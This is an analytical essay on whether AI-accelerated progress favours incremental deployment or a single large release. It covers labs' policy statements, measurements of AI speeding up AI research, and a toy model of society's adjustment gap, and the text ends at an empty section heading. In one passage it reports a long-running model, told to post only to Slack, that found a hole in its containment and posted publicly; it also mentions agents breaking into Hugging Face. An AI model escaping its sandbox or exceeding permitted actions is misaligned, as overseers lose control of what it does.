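# Incremental deployment or one large release when AI speeds up progress

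## The claim and what its terms mean

In February 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a strategy statement titled *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written by its chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which the company meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman argues that such systems should reach the public gradually, writing that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". In the next sentence, he says he expects powerful AI "to make the rate of progress in the world much faster" and thinks it "better to adjust to this incrementally".

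This argument is for a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system, watches what people do with it, fixes what goes wrong, and then releases a stronger one. The alternative is to keep the intermediate systems in the laboratory and release only a much more capable one at the end. Altman later wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* that iterative deployment was controversial at first and has become the industry standard. It may well be a good policy, but whether faster progress is a reason for it is a narrower and harder question.

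### The reasons OpenAI gave

In the 2023 text, Altman argued mainly that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand what is happening, try the systems for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation. It also lets society work out what it wants from AI while the stakes are still fairly low. He added that most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong, which made planning without experience very difficult, so he put more trust in a tight feedback loop between release and correction. He also wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations, where a failure leaves no second attempt. These reasons rested on a general belief that more use of AI does good, because it spreads power and brings in more people with new ideas.

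Hardly any of this depends on speed. Legislators need time to regulate a slow technology too, and experts can mispredict it just as badly. Only the second of the two sentences concerns speed. The word "this" there refers to a world in which new science and products arrive sooner. Releasing a series of chatbots lets people get used to chatbots, but it is a further assumption that the same releases prepare them for medicines, weapons or business methods that arrive sooner because of AI, including AI that its developer never releases.

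Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift at some point, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. The harms he had in mind were help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. He named no threshold for changing the plans, though elsewhere in the text he called for public standards on when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

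OpenAI's 2025 restatement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, was more specific about what the company might do if risks became unacceptable. It could test a model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or withhold the model and release the tools and technologies it had developed. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the 2025 text put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He read it as favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI waited for such evidence before holding back a normal release, it would act late, and the delay would be more harmful the faster capabilities rose.

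### Three speeds behind the word "gradual"

"Gradual" can describe how fast developers build AI systems, how fast they release them, or how fast people adopt them. The pace of building sets the *frontier*, the capability of the best system that exists, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use it. The pace of release determines what the public can use. The pace of adoption depends on how many people and firms use a released system, and for how much of what they do.

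A developer can be fast on one of these and slow on another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which building ran far ahead of release. In 2026 the company built a model that could work unattended for very long periods and that disproved a mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős, but it kept the model in limited use among its own staff. In one internal test, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a hole in the software meant to contain it, then posted to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work, and restored limited access.

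Uptake can lag further. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expected capabilities to rise rapidly over the following few years while daily life stayed "surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia.

The 2023 text discusses more than one of these speeds. Besides releasing in steps, Altman wanted a slow *takeoff*, the stretch of time between the first AGI and much more powerful successors, and he thought that leading developers might have to coordinate to slow development at critical points. OpenAI's more recent statements emphasize slowing development much more. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected the current speed of progress to last into recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems drive the development of their successors. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough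 to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His advice concerns how fast a company scales, and a company could follow or ignore it regardless of how many of its systems it released.

"Continuous" causes similar trouble. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had once pictured AGI as a single discontinuous moment and now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that, in such a world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that continuous progress can still be extremely steep. Forecasters call progress continuous when each new observation fits the trend extrapolated from past data, however fast that trend rises. OpenAI itself predicted that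 AGI would start to transform the world within a few years and leave it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. The objection seems right on this point, because a smooth curve makes the future easier to predict but doesn't give anyone more time to prepare for it.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Let *F*(*t*) be the frontier's level of capability at time *t*, on whatever scale one prefers. The *rate of progress* is *F*′(*t*), the capability gained per year, and *acceleration* is a rise in that rate, so that *F*″(*t*) is greater than zero. "Rate of progress" can also mean the rate in science and technology generally, as it does in Altman's sentence, and the two rates need not move together.

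Arguments for caution often rest on the level of AI capability alone. A system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whether the developer took one year or ten to build it. The most recent version of Altman's case, in *Our principles* (2026), is of this type. It holds that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability. If every level needs a certain amount of time, then levels that arrive faster are a reason to slow development, and releasing each one promptly does not give society the time it lacks.

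Suppose that frontier capability rises by 10 points a year and a developer releases its best system once a year, so each release is a 10-point step for the public. If progress accelerates to 40 points a year, annual releases become 40-point steps. To keep the steps at 10 points, the developer must release every three months, which gives users three months to get used to each system instead of twelve. A "small" step can mean one that is small in capability or one that is well spaced in time. A developer can offer both when progress is slow, but has to choose between them when it accelerates, unless development is slowed as well.

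*Adjustment speed* is the amount of new capability that people, firms and institutions can absorb per year. If *R*(*t*) is the capability released so far and *A*(*t*) is the capability to which society has adjusted, the *adjustment gap* is *R*(*t*) − *A*(*t*). A developer that holds a system back keeps this gap small for the moment but builds up unreleased capability, *F*(*t*) − *R*(*t*). This is one form of *overhang*, unused potential that can turn into a sudden jump. In the example, withholding for six months builds up 5 points of unreleased capability at the slower rate of progress and 20 at the faster one.

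Computing power can form an overhang too. If researchers stop work on AGI for some years while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever resumes the work can scale up at once. In the Alignment Forum's copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman reported that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would leave less of a compute overhang. This argument supports building AGI sooner but doesn't show what a developer should release.

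### A stronger system or a wider audience

*Incremental deployment* means releasing a series of systems as the developer builds them, each somewhat more capable than the last. A *single large release* means withholding the intermediate systems and releasing only a much more capable one at the end. *Staged access* means releasing the same system to a widening group of users. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration requested something similar in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own unreleased systems for real work, including AI research. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI treats it as a separate stage between research in sealed environments and external release.

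Staged access is compatible with either policy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence, whose stated plan was a "straight shot" to superintelligence with no products along the way. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that even under that plan he would release the finished system gradually, and that plans differ only in what is released first. That would be a single large release with staged access. It would prevent a sudden flood of users but would not give the world earlier experience with weaker systems, which Altman's argument depends on.

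OpenAI's own use of the term blurs the difference. The company concluded from the episode with the long-running model that iterative deployment works. In that episode, it gave a small group access to one model, found faults that its tests had missed, fixed them and restored the group's access. This is good evidence for staged access and for close monitoring of internal deployment, but it is little evidence about whether publicly releasing a weaker model makes a stronger one safer.

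*Learning by doing* means discovering a technology's harms by using it at scale, as when a drug's rare side effect appears only after a million patients have taken it. *Learning by waiting* means discovering harms as time passes, whatever the scale of use, for instance because researchers elsewhere publish a better test. Only learning by doing gives a reason to release a technology. *Irreversibility* means that a technology is impossible or very difficult to withdraw once people have adopted it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

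### The inference in five premises

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, by Scott Alexander, and *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, by Nate Soares, both reply to OpenAI's document as a whole. The document's central inference, from faster progress to incremental deployment, is easier to test in pieces. It requires something like the following.

1. Progress speeds up. AI substantially raises the yearly gain in AI capability, in science and technology generally, or in both.
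2. Adjustment has a limited speed. People, firms and institutions can absorb only so much new capability a year, and AI does not raise that limit as fast as it raises the rate of progress.
3. Small steps ease adjustment. Society copes better with a given level of capability if it has met weaker systems on the way there.
4. Use teaches lessons in time. Wide use of a weaker system reveals harms that testing and waiting would miss, the lessons still hold for its successor, and they arrive before the successor does.
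5. Releasing does not itself make matters worse. The money, attention and rivalry that a release brings do not speed up the frontier, or spread irreversible harm, by enough to cancel the gains.

The last three premises could favour small steps even if progress never accelerated. If progress does accelerate, withholding systems for any given period leads to a bigger jump at release, which strengthens the case for small steps. But there is also less time between one system and the next, so the fourth premise becomes harder to satisfy just when the argument depends on it most.

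The claim also comes from a company that earns money from its releases. Altman acknowledged this incentive in 2023. OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns at the time, partly, he said, so that it would not be tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. One commenter on the Alignment Forum still suspected that the case for an early AGI was a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway, and added that the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race between developers and made coordination harder. The point about the race is more useful because it disputes the fifth premise directly and would matter just as much if OpenAI's motives were good.

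There is some evidence that companies do not always act on the incentive. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, and in September of that year it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but this is the company's own description, in a text that asks rivals to accept common standards. Sutskever is perhaps the better witness, because his company had no product to sell and had said it planned to avoid selling one. He told Patel that he had nevertheless come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine a powerful system they have not seen.

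## How far AI is speeding up progress, and progress in what

The first of the five premises, that AI speeds up progress, could mean faster improvement in AI systems, faster discovery in science and technology generally, or faster change in the economy and daily life. A laboratory can double the pace at which its models improve while most firms work as they did before. Altman wrote about the rate of progress in the world, but nearly all the good measurements measure progress in AI itself.

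### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures the length of task that a model can complete. It timed programmers on a set of software tasks, then gave the same tasks to the models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could manage only tasks that take a person about two seconds, while GPT-5 could manage tasks of around three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the spring of 2026 METR had found the company's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that can be checked quickly, which much real work lacks.

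The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on this index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also found a 40% acceleration, from October 2024, in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. These accelerations are weak evidence that AI speeds up its own development, since a change of method by human researchers would explain them.

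Indices like this one depend on tests that models still fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach the top of the scale within months on tests meant to stay hard for years.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that stays useful for longer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict the next fragment of text in data they have not seen. The score is a logarithm of the model's uncertainty, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the most recent models have gone below 0.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, which the score does not measure. One credible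 measure was therefore nearly flat for much of the period in which Epoch's index sped up. It has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, though the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published self-reported figures on how much of their research AI does. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for each human workday. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But more than half of the successful tasks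 that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers gave agents very little high-level planning to do. Kahn describes the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but OpenAI counted effort, and an agent can spend a workday on an experiment that produces no useful result.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of research that AI performs. Its scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic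 acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The share of the work that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster a project gets done. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before, because everything else takes as long as it did. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude began to produce so much code that human review became the constraint.

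The best outside check so far comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz quotes these conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

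The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant to the premise, because one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals without moving the frontier any faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

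The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the faster trend is assumed to start. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic fitted a trend with a break in it to its scores up to Mythos Preview. Growth rose by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 4.28 with the break at its successor, Opus 4.6, as the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* points out.

Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought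 it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

Anthropic had been slower to claim that AI had doubled the pace of progress. Its public risk report in August described a significant gain from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate in that version was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

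On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it changed its position and said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", so it is partly a forecast.

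Much of METR's evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's previous published estimate of the acceleration was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the only change in pace was a single jump at Mythos. If so, the public has seen less acceleration than has taken place.

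### Why a tenfold gain for researchers may only double the pace

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of the whole company.

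The two figures are compatible, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and has not seen the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

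Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range therefore becomes four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to perhaps ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

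Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double progress differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around five times. Anthropic had earlier suggested that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. On any of these estimates, the speed-up a researcher experiences in her own work is much larger than the resulting speed-up in progress at the frontier.

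### When acceleration sustains itself

A one-off doubling of the pace of progress would be enough for the first premise to hold. If the pace keeps rising on its own, the argument from speed becomes much more urgent, because any fixed speed of adjustment falls further behind every year.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that can do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gives the developer more or better automated researchers, which improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more work.

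Whether progress accelerates depends on which force is stronger. Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles when the total research input to date doubles. Then software capability, *S*, is proportional to *I*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *I* is the total input. Once AI does all the research, input accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*, so the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*<sup>(*r*−1)/*r*</sup>. This growth rate rises over time if *r* is greater than one, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of capability, and falls if *r* is less than one. Each doubling of capability takes about 71% as long as the one before if *r* is 2, and twice as long if *r* is ½.

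Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a given standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above one. They name two obstacles, the chips that experiments need and the months that training a new model can take. They think it may be possible to overcome both, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

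AI does not yet do all the research, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for this. They work with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Under their simplifying assumptions, acceleration in algorithmic efficiency sustains itself when

(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

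The return to research effort is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is nearly the same ratio as Forethought's *r*. In Eth and Davidson's simple case, the other two terms in effect multiply to one. If people still do important parts of the work, a better model adds less to research effort, and the product of all three terms can stay below one even when *r* is above one.

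Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents launched. They found signs that this effect is growing and did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate dates from September, before METR's study, and relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are hard to trust.

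These results are consistent with METR's doubling, because a loop with a strength below one still adds speed. It cannot keep growth accelerating, though, unless the company also adds chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work until the remaining parts limit overall progress. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's potential, AI can at most double its efficiency. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would halt the acceleration within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident of the conclusion. In 1965, I.J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But these results imply that an explosion would require both full automation of research and returns that do not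 diminish too fast.

### From AI research to science and the economy

An acceleration in AI research could leave other fields largely untouched. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are necessary for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They think a narrow acceleration might spread first to other work that is easy to verify, including much of coding and many parts of mathematics.

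OpenAI's reports on its recent models fit this pattern. Pachocki singles out cybersecurity and mathematics as the fields where the models have shown transformative abilities. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, and an attacker soon learns whether an exploit works, but a new drug still has to go through trials in patients. The evidence that science as a whole is accelerating is therefore thin, and forecasts of a century of discovery in a decade depend on gains in the quickly checked fields carrying over to the others.

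The economy won't necessarily change as a result either. A firm that writes code faster still has to decide what to build and find people who want it. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could hold back deployment considerably even if acceleration in AI research became self-sustaining.

Uptake also varies greatly between countries, so a single "adjustment speed" for society hides large differences. In Anthropic's Economic Index, Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times the level expected for its working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times.

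Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will lag well behind invention. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption can move only so fast because firms must reorganise work, staff must learn new habits, and regulators must confirm that a system is safe. The limits are stricter in fields where mistakes can kill people. On this view, even very rapid progress in the laboratory would take decades to change the economy, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

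This is plausible for most of the economy. The best reply is that AI research is an exception. The laboratories that build the models are also among their most eager users. They can try a new model before anyone else, measure the results quickly and use the gains to build the next one, so the feedback loop can run without hospitals or insurers adopting anything. The limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe also appear inside the laboratories. The gap between OpenAI's median researcher and its heaviest users suggests that many staff have not yet learned to manage several agents, and human review of code became a constraint at Anthropic. But METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled despite such limits. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives little reason to expect progress at the frontier to slow down.

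### Which rate matters for which harm

AI is speeding up AI development, though how much remains uncertain. It is plausibly speeding up science too, but the effect is poorly measured. A doubling of pace inside one laboratory is little evidence about the wider economy, where adoption has its own limits. AI capabilities can therefore advance faster than they are adopted, and which of these two rates matters depends on the harm being considered.

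The risk of misuse closely tracks frontier AI capabilities. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only one capable model and doesn't have to reorganise a workplace to use it, so the risk depends on how fast the best system he can buy, download or steal is improving. The risks of internal deployment track frontier capabilities even more closely, because they begin before a model is released.

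Job losses depend on when people start using AI. A model that could do an accountant's work does not displace her until her employer or its clients adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue this can take much longer than building the model. Regulators have to deal with the pace of both development and adoption. Stanford HAI finds that governance frameworks and education systems are struggling to keep up with AI, but the time they have to respond varies. A security agency may have weeks to respond to a model that finds software flaws, far less than the years a school has to respond to a changing job market.

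Release policy therefore affects these harms differently. If a developer withholds a model, it immediately keeps that model's dangerous capabilities from most outsiders, but it does much less to slow job losses while firms are still working out how to use the models they already have.

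## The argument from limited speed of adjustment

If society can adjust to only so much new capability in a year, one large release leaves it further behind than the same gain spread over several releases. This is the most direct argument for deploying in small steps when progress speeds up. Whether the argument still holds when progress is very fast depends on how the limit on adjustment works.

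### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the actual crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

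MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the case in which technology speeds up and people do not. If everything had sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would just have happened sooner. In a second version of their thought experiment, the century's technology arrives at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that such rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate, only that people would struggle to make decisions fast enough to keep up with it.

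This is a persuasive argument about pace, but it has little bearing on the size of steps. In the compressed century, inventions still arrive in their historical order, each building on the last, yet decision-makers are overwhelmed. Kennedy's 20 minutes, for example, would have been too short no matter how gradually missiles had improved.

### The adaptive limit

In *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, Nardo (2023) roughly estimates the "adaptive limit", the maximum rate at which the economy can adapt to new technology. When ChatGPT came out, running on the GPT-3.5 model, workers could use it to automate parts of their jobs. Their firms could then produce more, competitors would cut prices, and previously unprofitable industries would become viable. But prices and contracts change slowly, so the economy needs years to adjust.

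Nardo guesses that society needs 5 to 10 years to absorb a shock the size of GPT-3.5, based on the length of university courses (3 to 6 years), the time between job changes (5 to 10 years) and the length of large government projects (2 to 10 years). But GPT-4 came out about three months after GPT-3.5. By this argument, OpenAI could have waited until some time between 2028 and 2033 to release GPT-4 without any loss to the economy. Nardo proposes limiting growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs to about 58% a year, which would have delayed GPT-4 until 2029.

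The claim that progress above the limit brings no benefit is too strong. It is more plausible that many of the benefits arrive late while some of the harms arrive immediately. Nardo reasons that standard economic theory predicts gains from technology only when the economy is close to equilibrium. But if the theory makes no prediction for an economy far from equilibrium, that isn't evidence that the gains there are zero. A firm that had not yet adopted GPT-3.5 could also have gone straight to GPT-4.

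Nardo's example of going too fast is also a case of incremental deployment, in which OpenAI released one model and then a somewhat better one three months later. Taken alone, the adaptive limit is therefore an argument for slower development, which is the conclusion Nardo draws.

### A model of the adjustment gap

A small illustrative model with invented numbers can separate the effect of pace from the effect of step size. The model does not come from any of these works.

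Suppose that frontier capability starts at zero and grows by *g* points a year. Society can absorb only released capability, and at most *a* points of it a year. A developer can make one release after *T* years, or *n* equal releases at regular intervals, the last also at *T*. We compare the largest adjustment gap (released minus absorbed capability) under each policy.

With one release, society has nothing to absorb before *T*, so the gap at that moment is *gT*.

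With steps, a release of *gT*/*n* points comes every *T*/*n* years. If *g* is no greater than *a*, society finishes absorbing each release before the next one arrives, and the gap never exceeds *gT*/*n*. If *g* is greater than *a*, a backlog builds up. By the time of the last release, society has been absorbing at full speed since the first one, which is *T*(1 − 1/*n*) years. The gap is then

*gT* − *aT*(1 − 1/*n*).

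Let society absorb 10 points a year, and let the developer choose between one release after two years and eight releases three months apart.

| Frontier growth per year (*g*) | Largest gap, one release | Largest gap, eight steps | Saving from steps | Saving as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 40 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 44% |
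| 40 | 80 | 62.5 | 17.5 | 22% |

Until *g* reaches *a*, acceleration strengthens the case for steps, as Altman's inference requires. Doubling the frontier's growth from 5 points to 10 doubles the saving. Above 10 points, the saving stays at 17.5 points because society is already absorbing as much as it can. Making the steps smaller barely helps. If the frontier grows 40 points a year, even a continuous stream of tiny releases would leave a gap of 60 points.

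Slowing frontier development narrows the gap much more. If growth falls from 40 points a year to 10 and the developer keeps releasing every three months, the largest gap falls from 62.5 points to 2.5. It stays at 2.5 throughout the eight years it takes to reach the same 80 points of capability. But society can use the extra time only if the developer releases systems along the way. If it released nothing until it reached 80 points, the gap would still be 80. Incremental release therefore helps most when development is slow enough for people to keep up.

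### Proposals to limit the pace

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published three months after Altman's essay, raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit growth in frontier capability to "a certain rate per year", which would cap *g* in the model. One stated purpose was to help society integrate the systems smoothly.

Altman returned to the idea in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety* quotes him saying that developers may have to pace their work so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". He still argues from society's limited speed of adjustment, but here he uses it to support slower development.

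On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Waiting would slow the feedback loop in AI research whether or not the public has access to the model. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

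OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as human capabilities grow and as developers become more confident in their safety methods. In the model's terms, this limits the gap between the frontier and what people can handle, without limiting the size of each step.

### If harm rises faster than the gap

In the model so far, a gap of 80 points is twice as bad as a gap of 40. It could be much more than twice as bad, because regulators and insurers can partly make up for courts that fall behind, but not if they have fallen behind too.

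Suppose that harm rises with the square of the gap. At 10 points a year, the harm is 400 with one release and about 6 with eight steps, a reduction of 394. At 40 points a year, it is 6,400 with one release and about 3,906 with eight steps, a reduction of 2,494. The reduction now keeps growing as the frontier speeds up, roughly in proportion to its speed once *g* is well above *a*. If harm behaves like this, Altman's inference holds at high speed too, because the 17.5 points that steps remove from the gap are the most harmful ones.

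But the saving falls from 98% to 39% of the total. Slowing the frontier from 40 points to 20 while keeping the eight steps would reduce the harm to about 506. So a steeper harm curve makes steps more valuable, and a slower pace even more valuable.

### The break-even point

The comparison assumes that the frontier moves equally fast under both policies. But a public release can attract investment and provoke rivals, and if this raises *g*, the faster frontier offsets some of the benefit of releasing in steps. Whether releases raise *g*, and by how much, is a separate empirical question, but the model shows how large the increase would have to be to cancel the benefit.

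Let early releases raise the frontier's growth from *g* to *g* + *d*. The largest gap with steps is then (*g* + *d*)*T* − *aT*(1 − 1/*n*), as long as the new rate exceeds *a*. With one release it is still *gT*. The two are equal when

*d* = *a*(1 − 1/*n*),

which in the example is 8.75 points a year. This number doesn't depend on *g*. As a percentage, however, it shrinks as the frontier gets faster. At 10 points a year, steps lose their advantage only if they speed up the frontier by more than 87.5%. At 40 points a year, 22% is enough.

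Suppose releasing early makes the frontier advance 30% faster. At an original pace of 10 points a year, incremental deployment still leaves a much smaller gap than one large release, 8.5 points against 20. At 40 points a year it leaves a larger one, 86.5 points against 80. The break-even point is the same if harm rises with the square of the gap, because two policies with equal gaps also cause equal harm.

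The calculation slightly understates the case for releasing in steps, because it applies the faster growth from the start, before the developer has released anything. If growth rises only after the first release, the break-even increase is *a* itself, which is 10 points a year, or 25% at the higher speed. This barely changes the conclusion that, as progress accelerates, a developer needs to be more confident that its releases are not adding to the acceleration.

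### Adjusting before release

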